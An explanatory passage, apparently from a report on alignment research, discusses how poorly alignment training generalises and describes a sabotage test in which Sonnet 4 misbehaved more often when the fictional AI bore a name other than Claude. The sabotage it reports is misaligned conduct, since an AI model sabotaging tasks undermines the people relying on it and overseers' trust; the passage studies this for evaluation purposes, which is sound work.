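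In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This only partly conflicts with *Teaching Claude Why*, published seven months earlier, in which Kutasov and colleagues also found that the obvious method, training on examples like the test, generalised poorly. Their better methods were exceptions that took a lot of searching to find, and their evidence came mostly from smaller models and a limited set of tests. Lindsey's statement is the safer default for a new model, and a developer who believes a particular method generalises better should show it on tasks unlike any used in training.

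In a version of the sabotage test, Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the model then behaves less like the character Anthropic trained and more like the AIs in its original training text, many of which come from science fiction. Companies often choose their own name for an assistant built on someone else's model, and they should test it under that name.
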